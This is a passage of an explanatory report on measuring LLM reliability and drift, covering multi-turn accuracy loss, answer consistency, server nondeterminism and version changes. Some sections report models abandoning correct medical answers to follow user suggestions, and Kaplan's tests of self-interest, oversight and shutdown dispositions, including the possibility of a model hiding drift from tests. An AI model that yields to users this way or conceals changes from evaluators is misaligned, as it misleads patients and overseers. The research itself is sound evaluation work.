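All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. In early 2026 Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most on the Python task, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. *TurnWise* (2026), a different test of chat ability by other researchers, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in its own one-turn replies.

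Losses also vary enough between systems to change which one scores highest. In the speech experiment, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model did best on full instructions, at 85.0%, but scored 55.0% on sharded ones, well below GPT-4o Realtime. A buyer going by one-turn scores would have chosen a model that did badly in conversation. A fifth system, LEGO, scored 77.5% in all three conditions.

Training can recover much of the lost accuracy. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold back in the early turns and, at the last turn, to answer as they would have if they had received everything at once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, accuracy on sharded tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model's own one-turn replies served as the training target, so nobody had to supply correct answers. The result fits the explanation that models answer too early, and it suggests that the fault comes from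 how developers have trained models so far rather than from a fixed limit on what models can do.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to users expressing themselves vaguely and the model misreading what they want. It tests a "mediator" that rewrites the user's messages as one clear instruction before the main model sees them. This reduced the loss for several models. But the concatenated condition had already shown that models can do the tasks when they get one clear instruction. The mediator would therefore be expected to help whether the main model misunderstands the user or relies too heavily on its own early answers.

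*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the format of the conversation history, which does not show the model which turns matter most. Its method scores each earlier piece for relevance to the goal and gives the model the whole scored list at the last turn. This beat ordinary sharded conversation in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. But the scored list also repeats every piece at the end, much as recap does, and recap helps without any scores. This comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of the scores from that of the repetition.

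### When the user suggests something wrong

Everything Jay's simulated user says is true, but people who ask about their health often suggest their own diagnoses, and many of these are wrong. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 models respond to such suggestions, using multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, Indian medical entrance exams and case reports in the medical journal JAMA and its sister journals.

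The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. At each later turn, the user suggests another wrong answer, and the model can stick with its choice or switch. It gets credit only if it still has the right answer after every suggestion. The baseline is the usual format, in which the model sees all the options at once.

On the US exam questions, accuracy was 16.4 points lower on average when the options came one at a time. In a second version, Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, so the model should have kept replying "None of the above". Accuracy in that version was 32.4 points lower on average.

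The loss varied greatly from model to model. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but its rate of correctly holding to "None of the above" fell by 29.5 points. A test of only its ability to defend a right answer would have missed the larger drop. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, lost 40 to 60 points of accuracy. A few of the smallest models did slightly better when the options came one at a time.

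Guo and colleagues also tested whether models switch answers for good reasons. After the model correctly answered "None of the above", the user suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Many models accepted both at nearly the same rate, in some cases about half the time. They seem to have switched because the user made a suggestion, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

The losses in the medical experiment are hard to compare with those in the sharded experiments because the scoring differs. The final version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sharded conversation gets the score of its best answer, so wrong answers don't lower the score if the model also gives a right one. In the medical experiment, the model can go wrong at several points, and one mistake is enough to fail.

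Errors accumulate over a conversation even when the chance of an error at each turn stays constant, so some of the loss that Guo and colleagues measured is probably not within-session drift, though the distinction makes no difference to a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis.

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added distractions to existing benchmark questions and tested nine models in conversations of at most three turns. The questions came from AIME and GSM8K for mathematics, HealthBench for medicine, and StrongReject for harmful requests that a model should refuse. The distractions, called "baits", include a wrong answer offered by the user, a false statement placed before the question, a related but useless fact, and the question "Are you sure?" For HealthBench and StrongReject, the researchers also generated conversations with users who differed in first language,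 education, manner and health insurance.

The main measure is the share of questions that a model answered correctly at first but got wrong after the change. Performance fell considerably on three of the four benchmarks. On HealthBench, a useless fact had the strongest effect, turning 27.2% of right answers into wrong ones. In some cases, the simulated users' traits alone turned more than 17% of right answers into wrong ones. Results were steadier on StrongReject, where only two kinds of bait pushed the rate above 10%.

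These rates probably overstate the harm, because the measure doesn't account for chance. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right and a tester asks all the questions twice without changing anything, the model will get 10% of the questions it first answered correctly wrong the second time. Kondrup and colleagues also report how many answers changed in either direction, which helps, but the fairest comparison would be with a repeat of the same prompt.

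The samples are also small. AIME has only 15 problems, and the researchers used 100 questions each from HealthBench and StrongReject. When they asked a model grader whether the altered questions still set the same task, it approved only 35% of those from StrongReject, compared with at least 93% from each of the other three benchmarks. The researchers attribute the low figure partly to the grader's refusal to handle harmful requests. The experiment is good evidence that a turn or two of distraction can change answers, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

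### Long coding sessions

The conversations so far have all been short, but programmers may work with a coding assistant for hours while it reads files, runs commands and edits code. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such sessions from 29 volunteers, who had used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The longest session had 2,484 user messages.

To look for drift without disturbing a session, the researchers copy the conversation up to a chosen point and add an unrelated question to the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They record the model's reply and discard the copy. As a control, they ask the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns, because a long prompt could affect a model regardless of its content.

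A model grader scores each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matches the manner of a typical assistant. "I don't have preferences" would score high, and an enthusiastic case for Python would score low. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the real session moved the model away from its usual manner.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, in which the assistant had taken 9,643 steps. They scored how closely each model kept to the usual manner after the real session and after filler, and measured how much lower the score was after the real session. For 17 of the models this gap was at least 0.30, a tenth of the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest gaps, 0.83. Three models had gaps slightly below zero, but for different reasons. Llama 3.3 70B was stable, scoring about 2.6 after both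 the real session and the filler. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 after both, so it was already far from the usual manner and had little room to drift.

A later test of newer models gave equally mixed results. The gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. In the long session, some models changed almost immediately and others after a few dozen steps. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had nearly the same effect as the real history. The effect seems to depend on the model having just read a real coding conversation, and much less on its length or exact content.

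Compaction had almost no effect either. When a session becomes too long for the context window, the coding software replaces the older part with a summary, which could reset the model's manner or worsen the drift. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to +0.019). This was within the range Ding and colleagues had defined in advance as no meaningful change.

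The researchers also found no drift on simple facts. After the same long session, they asked 22 models questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" The gap was zero for 21 of them, and missing replies caused the one exception. A preference for Python therefore doesn't mean a model has become worse at arithmetic, and many users would not consider it a fault.

When asked for a single command and nothing else, four Claude models typically wrote replies 2 to 8 times as long after the real session as after filler. Newer models mostly followed strict formats well. Real history helped models continue the same coding task because it contained the file names and error messages they needed.

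The measured size of the drift depends heavily on the grader. Across the 57 sessions, the main grader gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but the averages from five graders ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The graders agreed better on the ranking of models by drift than on how far any model drifted. The main experiment also gave all 23 models a transcript that Claude had written, so it measured how they respond to another assistant's words. They might respond differently to a long session of their own.

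Accuracy over long histories also depends on the model. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants that must find evidence in earlier text and images, GPT-5 kept 94.0% of its correct answers when the conversation became very long. Open models lost far more, and some of the smaller ones failed almost completely.

### Whether losses in real use are larger

All of these faults can appear in tests without a released product. Laban and colleagues estimate that their main experiment cost about $5,000 for all 15 models, and preparing 100 instructions took about three hours of manual work. A developer could easily run such a test before each release. This is strong evidence against the claim that drift within a session shows up only in use. If a developer's tests missed it, the most likely reason is that they were all one turn long.

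The experiments are weaker evidence of how often real users encounter the fault. Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger than the ones they measured, because their simulated user is unusually cooperative. It states the goal in the first message, supplies every necessary detail by the end, and never misunderstands a reply or gives up. The scoring is generous too. If Jay's assistant says "3 hours" on the fourth turn, the simulated user carries on and mentions the melting, giving the assistant another chance to answer. A person without the answer key might accept the 3 hours and leave.

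Laban also expects larger losses when users change their minds, according to The Decoder. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Minds* by turning tasks into conversations in which the user withdraws or replaces some requirements. Across 627 cases, the average score fell 19%, from 0.476 to 0.384, as outdated information built up in the conversations. Giving the model a correct statement of what the user finally wanted improved performance, but not to the one-turn level. The result supports Laban's prediction, although these conversations were artificial too.

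In other ways, the simulated user is harder to work with than many real people. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) includes the prompt for such a simulator, which describes the user as "inherently lazy" and forbids revealing more than one piece at a time. Real users can give several details at once, point out a mistake, or start again. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to summarise all the requirements and pasting the summary into a new conversation, and note that some programmers already open new conversations as often as they can. A company can also instruct its assistant to ask questions before it answers, which the researchers deliberately did not do.

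The average loss over all use must also be smaller than the loss in long conversations, because most conversations have only one turn, at least in WildChat. Many of the longer ones probably resemble the translation task, in which later messages add work without changing what came before.

The evidence therefore supports larger losses for users who change their minds or accept an early answer, but it does not show that the average real conversation goes worse than the simulated ones. That depends on how often real people do each of these things, which simulations alone cannot establish.

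## Experiments that repeat or reword the same prompt, on one day and months apart

The sharded conversations gave very different results from one run to the next, but a model can also give different answers to a single message. Testers measure this inconsistency by sending the same prompt, or rewordings of it, several times on one day. Repeating the prompts months later can reveal drift, provided the testers know how much the answers vary on a single day.

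### Right at least once or right every time

Suppose the rail assistant handles a certain kind of refund correctly in 90% of runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an assistant succeeds in 90% of single runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 43%. The assistant would need to succeed in 98.7% of single runs to raise pass^8 to 90%.

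Pass@k suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, but pass^k is a better fit for a refund desk, where eight customers with the same problem get one attempt each.

Pass@8 and pass^8 together separate inconsistency from inability, as aptitude and unreliability do in the sharded experiments. If the assistant solves each of ten tasks 90% of the time, pass@8 is nearly 100% and pass^8 is 43%. If it always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth, both are 90%.

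Repeating a whole benchmark and comparing the average scores reveals little about whether individual answers change. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran a set of exam questions about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, five times for every combination of model and prompt. The best and worst runs of a combination differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, which is good evidence that the ranking of the models was not an accident of one run. But similar averages can hide changes in individual answers. If 100 answers in a 1,000-question test each had an equal chance of being right or wrong, the average score would still have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, because most of the changes would cancel out.

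### Agents that repeat whole tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured consistency task by task. They tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated user and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26.

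Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero, except for reasoning models, which don't let users change it. They then varied the conditions in three ways: they had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the data the tools returned.

For each task, the researchers calculated the share of successful runs, p̂, and scored the agent's consistency as:

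(2p̂ − 1)²

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The score is symmetrical, so five failures also score 1. With only five runs, the score is coarse. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

The score for robustness to rewording is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Robustness to tool failures and to changed formats is scored the same way. These ratios compare averages, so an agent that got ten tasks newly wrong and ten newly right after rewording would still score 1.

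Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency and robustness with a measure of how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Over the 24 months of releases, this overall reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but note that task difficulty and testing method could also explain the difference. They left safety out of the average because averaging would hide a rare severe violation. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

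Consistency from run to run was low for all the models. Agents took similar kinds of action each time but in varying order, and their use of computing resources also varied a lot. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which leads to more variation between runs. Another possible reason is that the formula gives a small model full marks for consistency on hard tasks that it fails every time. High consistency alone is therefore not a good reason for a buyer to prefer a small model.

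Rewording tasks affected agents' accuracy more than technical faults did. Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data arrived in a new format, but the effect of rewording varied greatly between models. This is another reason for benchmarks to use several wordings of each task. However, the comparison depends on how severe the faults were and on whether GPT-4o's rewordings kept the meaning of each task, since an agent could lose marks for following a wording that had subtly changed it. The researchers also acknowledge that they tried only some of the changes that agents encounter in practice.

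The study covers two benchmarks and uses one set of surrounding software for each. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* website notes that the same agent could be reliable on one kind of task and much less reliable on another. The rail company would learn more from running fifty of its own refund cases five times each than from an agent's published reliability score.

### Very easy questions

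Agents' tasks are long, and an error at any step can ruin the result. *Humanity's First Exam*, a paper by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), describes a benchmark that looks for inconsistency on questions most people find easy. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, and each family has four closely related versions of a task. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

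The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and solved every family of related prompts at least once in four tries (pass@4). Their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently was 7.6 points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst. Even the worst model solved nearly every family at least once, so its pass@4 score was almost as high as those of the leaders.

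Part of the fall comes from the stricter rule itself, because four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed only 88.5% of the time. The stricter score is still the useful one for a company that wants to run a task thousands of times without a person checking each result.

The benchmark probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. An original question was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would be surprising. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it excludes the easy questions that all five models got right every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. An assistant that handles only written refund requests might therefore have a much smaller problem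 than the 85.8% suggests.

### How a busy server changes an answer

The same request often gets different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) and the replies should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences to changes in the number of other requests that the server is processing.

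Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in a format called floating point, which rounds them to a limited number of digits. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens when it adds the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

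This alone would not make replies vary, because a computer could add the numbers in the same order every time. The order changes through a series of steps:

1. To save time, the server groups requests that arrive together into a batch and processes them at once.
2. A graphics processor has many cores that work in parallel. With a large batch, each core can take a whole sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and adds up their partial results.
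3. The size of the batch therefore affects the order of the additions, which slightly changes the rounding and hence the probabilities of the next token.
4. Usually this makes no difference. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, the change in rounding can decide which comes out on top.
5. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two replies can then go separate ways.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model writing a reply normally doesn't use operations that add the processor cores' results in whatever order they arrive. That unpredictable order is a more common explanation for why replies vary. A server that received exactly the same batch of requests twice would produce exactly the same replies. But a customer can't control which other customers' requests are in the batch, so the variation looks random to the customer.

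To measure the effect, the company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model from Alibaba 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The eighty different texts therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, and the experiment didn't count how many replies disagreed on a fact. The same mechanism could matter more in a task with many steps, where a small early difference may lead an agent to use a different tool. Rabanser's team chose temperature zero partly so that any variation would come from sources like this rather than from deliberate random sampling.

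The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also slows the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Only whoever runs the server can make the change, so a company that rents a model through an API has to accept the variation or ask its supplier to remove it.

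Removing the variation between runs would make tests easier to repeat. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a customer who words the question differently may get a different answer.

### March and June 2023

In spring 2023 many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. Testing this requires asking the model the same questions on different dates. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, using questions from 21 benchmarks, some asked monthly and others daily, and found mostly small changes in its scores.

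Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported much larger ones. OpenAI's API offered March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers sent the same prompts to both versions of each model at a temperature of 0.1, without adding a system prompt. In one task, the prompt asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no.

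The first version of the study used 500 numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always replying "yes", or zero by always replying "no", without doing any arithmetic. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon afterwards, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The critique concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed. It distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust regularly through cheaper fine-tuning. The results showed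 a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues then revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. The composite row below follows from the other two rows, assuming the primes stayed the same.

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | about 70% | nearly 100% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

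The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% is still large, but much smaller than a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. In June the model called nearly every number composite, which accounts for its score of 51.1%.

The March figure seems to contradict the critique, because a model that called everything prime would have scored 50%. The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. The revised study drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. The critique used only products of two primes, neither below 30. The March version could apparently spot many of the composites with small factors, but called most of the others prime.

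The two sides also disagree about the March model's working. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its replies by hand and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions right. The critique argues that listing the possible factors and then declaring that none divides the number doesn't count as checking. It concedes that the boundary is unclear, because a model might correctly state that 7 is not a factor without writing out the remainder.

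By June, the average length of GPT-4's replies had fallen from 638 characters to about 4, because the model ignored the instruction to think step by step and just answered "No". Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall in accuracy came from the missing steps. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Its March version tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion, while the June version reasoned first.

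### Changes that depend on the scoring

The study's programming task shows how much a measured change can depend on the grader. The researchers sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% in March and 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the judge from running it. Once the researchers stripped out everything that wasn't code, the judge accepted 52% in March and 70% in June. If anything, the code had improved, but the rise of nine problems out of 50 is close to what chance could produce.

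In another test, GPT-4's compliance with an instruction to answer yes or no inside square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but wrote "Yes" with a capital letter. A person reading the replies would hardly have noticed the change, but it would have broken a program that looked for the lower-case word.

The critique accepts that such changes matter to users. People find prompts that work for them by trial and error, and companies build software that relies on the exact form of a model's replies. If an update breaks either, it doesn't help much to know that the model could still do the task with a different prompt. A test for drift should therefore score the form and content of replies separately.

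An average score can also hide changes in both directions. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old errors but made more new ones. A hospital that had checked the model's answers in March could not rely on those checks in June, even for questions the model had answered correctly.

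To tell how many of these changes were due to the update, the researchers measured how often an unchanged version of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the same questions, using a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Chance variation therefore explains at most about a quarter of the change. This comparison needed only one extra run of each version, and it is the strongest part of the evidence that GPT-3.5's behaviour had changed.

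The study is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced both models many times. It also compared two dated versions that customers could choose between, which is easier than detecting a change that a supplier doesn't announce. Such unannounced changes seem to happen. A later study found that ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed within two months under the same model name.

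### An instrument with a known margin of error

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats a test for drift over time as a laboratory treats new scales. The scales should give the same reading twice for the same object and the correct reading for a known weight, and their maker should state the smallest difference they can detect.

The instrument measures dispositions, a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests for self-interest by checking whether the model turns down chances to gain more access, resources or independence than its task requires. A model grader labels every reply as aligned or not. A similar set covers accepting human oversight, and another contains 35 harmful requests. Because the six wordings of a question tend to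 get similar answers, Kaplan counts each question as one piece of evidence instead of six. Miller's calculation for DROP grouped questions about the same passage for the same reason.

In the null test, each version of a model answers every question twice. Nothing changes between the two runs, so any difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation and only 2% to 16% from the grader, so adding questions would improve precision much more than finding a better grader.

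The null test also gives the resolution, the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the earlier formula for comparing two versions. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, the resolution on self-interest was about 3 points, because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and left little room for variation. With its reasoning switched off, or for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the resolution was between about 6.5 and 11 points. For harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so a model could become considerably more willing to help with them and the instrument could still miss the change.

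To supply the known weights, Kaplan trained the models further on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. None of the self-interest questions is about medicine, but earlier work had shown that such narrow training can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. The table shows the percentage-point change in Qwen's share of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

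| Share of harmful advice in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At 75% harmful advice, a test with reasoning on would have detected no change, and could have ruled out a change of about 3 points or more with good statistical support. With reasoning off, the same model had changed by 30 points. Similarly, on medical questions that it hadn't seen in training, the model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with reasoning off.

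A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at 75% harmful advice, the change shrank from about 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan considers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's original safety training. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and a test at one setting doesn't cover the others.

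The evidence that the instrument works is good but narrow. It detected changes that Kaplan had deliberately produced in two small open models, but it has not yet been tested on an unannounced update to a commercial product. Its questions did not come from real users, and two model graders gave them an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. This suggests that their resemblance to tests doesn't hide accidental changes, but it doesn't rule out a model that hides a change on purpose.

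### Watching for drift with fixed prompts

Sending the same prompts on different dates can detect drift over time. This method revealed changes in GPT-4's default answer and in the formatting marks around its code, as well as the effect of harmful training on Qwen. It is cheap, and anyone with access to the model can use it. The choice of questions led to a wrong first interpretation of the prime-number result, but the raw data made it possible to correct the mistake. Testers should keep every reply so that they can score it again if someone finds a fault in the grader.

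Before comparing two dates, a tester has to measure the noise under realistic conditions. Two runs in the same quiet hour may understate it, because the server's load hardly changes between them. In Kaplan's experiments, readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points across servers, as much as the smallest drift the instrument could detect. The rail company could run its questions at several times of day for a week before the update, and count a later change as drift only if it exceeds the differences within that week.

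A fixed set of prompts detects drift only in what it covers, and a broad score can miss a narrow change. In Kaplan's preliminary run of seven dispositions, training on harmful advice moved the combined score by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Covering more subjects helps only if each has enough questions to be scored separately. A set with three questions on each of fifty subjects would probably detect a general decline but miss that the model had stopped applying one refund rule.

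Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, but they also want benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, because agents can find the answers to a fixed set online. New questions make changes in a model harder to detect, because the two model versions no longer answer the same questions and a lower score may only mean that the new set is harder. A company could keep a private fixed set to detect change and add a smaller set of new questions to check that the fixed set still represents what customers ask.

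Most of these tests send stateless calls to a model, so they can detect an update to that model but miss a change to the rest of the product, such as a new system prompt.

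## The same prompts sent through an API and through ordinary user accounts

Researchers send the same prompt through an API and through a product, then compare the replies to find out how much the product's additions to the model matter.

### Eight hundred people's own accounts

Wang and colleagues found that the same prompts can produce different answers through an API and through ordinary user accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly through an API to the models the participants used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

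Each of the nine prompts asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as restaurants, films and companies. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's lists of companies but in 35% of the lists from people's accounts. For Patagonia, the clothing company, the figures were 91% and 37%. The answers from accounts varied more than those from the API on all nine prompts.

The other four prompts were benchmark questions. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a test of basic moral judgement. On one of the medical questions, the answers from user accounts covered all four options, while those from the API did not. This is more worrying than the result for Tesla, because a user's interests are a good reason to recommend a different company but not to change the answer to a medical exam question.

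The experiment shows that such differences exist, but not how common they are. The researchers chose benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied, and kept the survey to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer ones. Both models were small, and newer models have since surpassed them. Participants copied the text by hand, so some may have made mistakes or used different settings.

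The comparison also changes many things at once. An account may add memory, a system prompt, web search and filters, and the product may run a slightly different version of the model. Because the account replies came from hundreds of people's accounts, the results cannot show how much the replies to one person would have varied if that person had asked again.

### Imitation user histories

To study the effect of a user's history alone, Wang and colleagues added imitation histories to API calls. They tried three kinds, which they call "sock puppets":

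- a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat
- the WildChat conversations most relevant to the question
- a short description of an imaginary user

The descriptions produced the most varied recommendations, ahead of even real accounts. A tester who wants realistic replies therefore has to check that they vary in the same ways as real ones, as well as by the same amount.

The researchers then ran 514 MMLU questions with ten imitation users. Scores ranged more widely with random conversations or user descriptions than in plain repeats of the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every imitation user than in any plain run. The ranges were comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard where 0.6 points separated the top two.

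A range that wide could reorder a leaderboard, but the ranking would stay the same if every model faced the same ten histories and lost about the same number of points. Testing this would require running the leading models with the same histories, and this experiment covered only two small models.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on 23% of the questions, random histories led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that had not appeared in ten plain repeats. Some of these new answers would have appeared by chance. An option that a model picks 5% of the time has a 24% chance of being missing from the first ten replies but appearing in the next ten (0.95¹⁰ × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)). A second set of ten plain repeats would have shown how many of the new answers were due to the histories.

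### Personalisation or chance

Different answers to the same prompt are sometimes appropriate. A product that has stored a user's vegetarian diet should recommend different restaurants to that user. But if two customers with identical tickets get different refund deadlines because one of them likes cycling, at least one answer is wrong.

The Tesla result could reflect either useful personalisation or chance. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, by Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), shows how much recommendations can vary when a chatbot has no user history. The researchers took 117 shopping questions from public chat logs and put each to ChatGPT and Gemini three times, logged out and using a fresh browser profile each time.

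The researchers measured the overlap between two replies by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the total number of different products across the two. If two replies each list five phones and share two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The average overlap between repeated requests was 17.8% for ChatGPT and 28.7% for Gemini. For two lists of five, ChatGPT's figure would mean one or two shared products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

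Two friends may get different recommendations from ChatGPT even if their histories have no effect. To measure the effect of history, a tester could ask each account the same question several times. If replies from different accounts differ no more than replies from the same account, the test shows no sign of personalisation.

Comparisons between an API and a product also need to account for how much each varies when the same request is repeated. For the same shopping question, ChatGPT's website and API had only 12.0% of their cited web domains in common. Two requests to the website had 26.0% in common, and two requests to the API had 37.9%. The gap between the website and the API is still substantial compared with those figures.

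Repeating a question can show that an account's history changes the answer, but not whether it should. If the history mentions that the user has kidney disease, for example, advice about painkillers should change. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. But a user might welcome religious references in a conversation about grief, so a tester can't count every effect of religion as a fault. The tester has to decide which facts about a user should be allowed to change the answer to each kind of question.

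### Two weeks of real history

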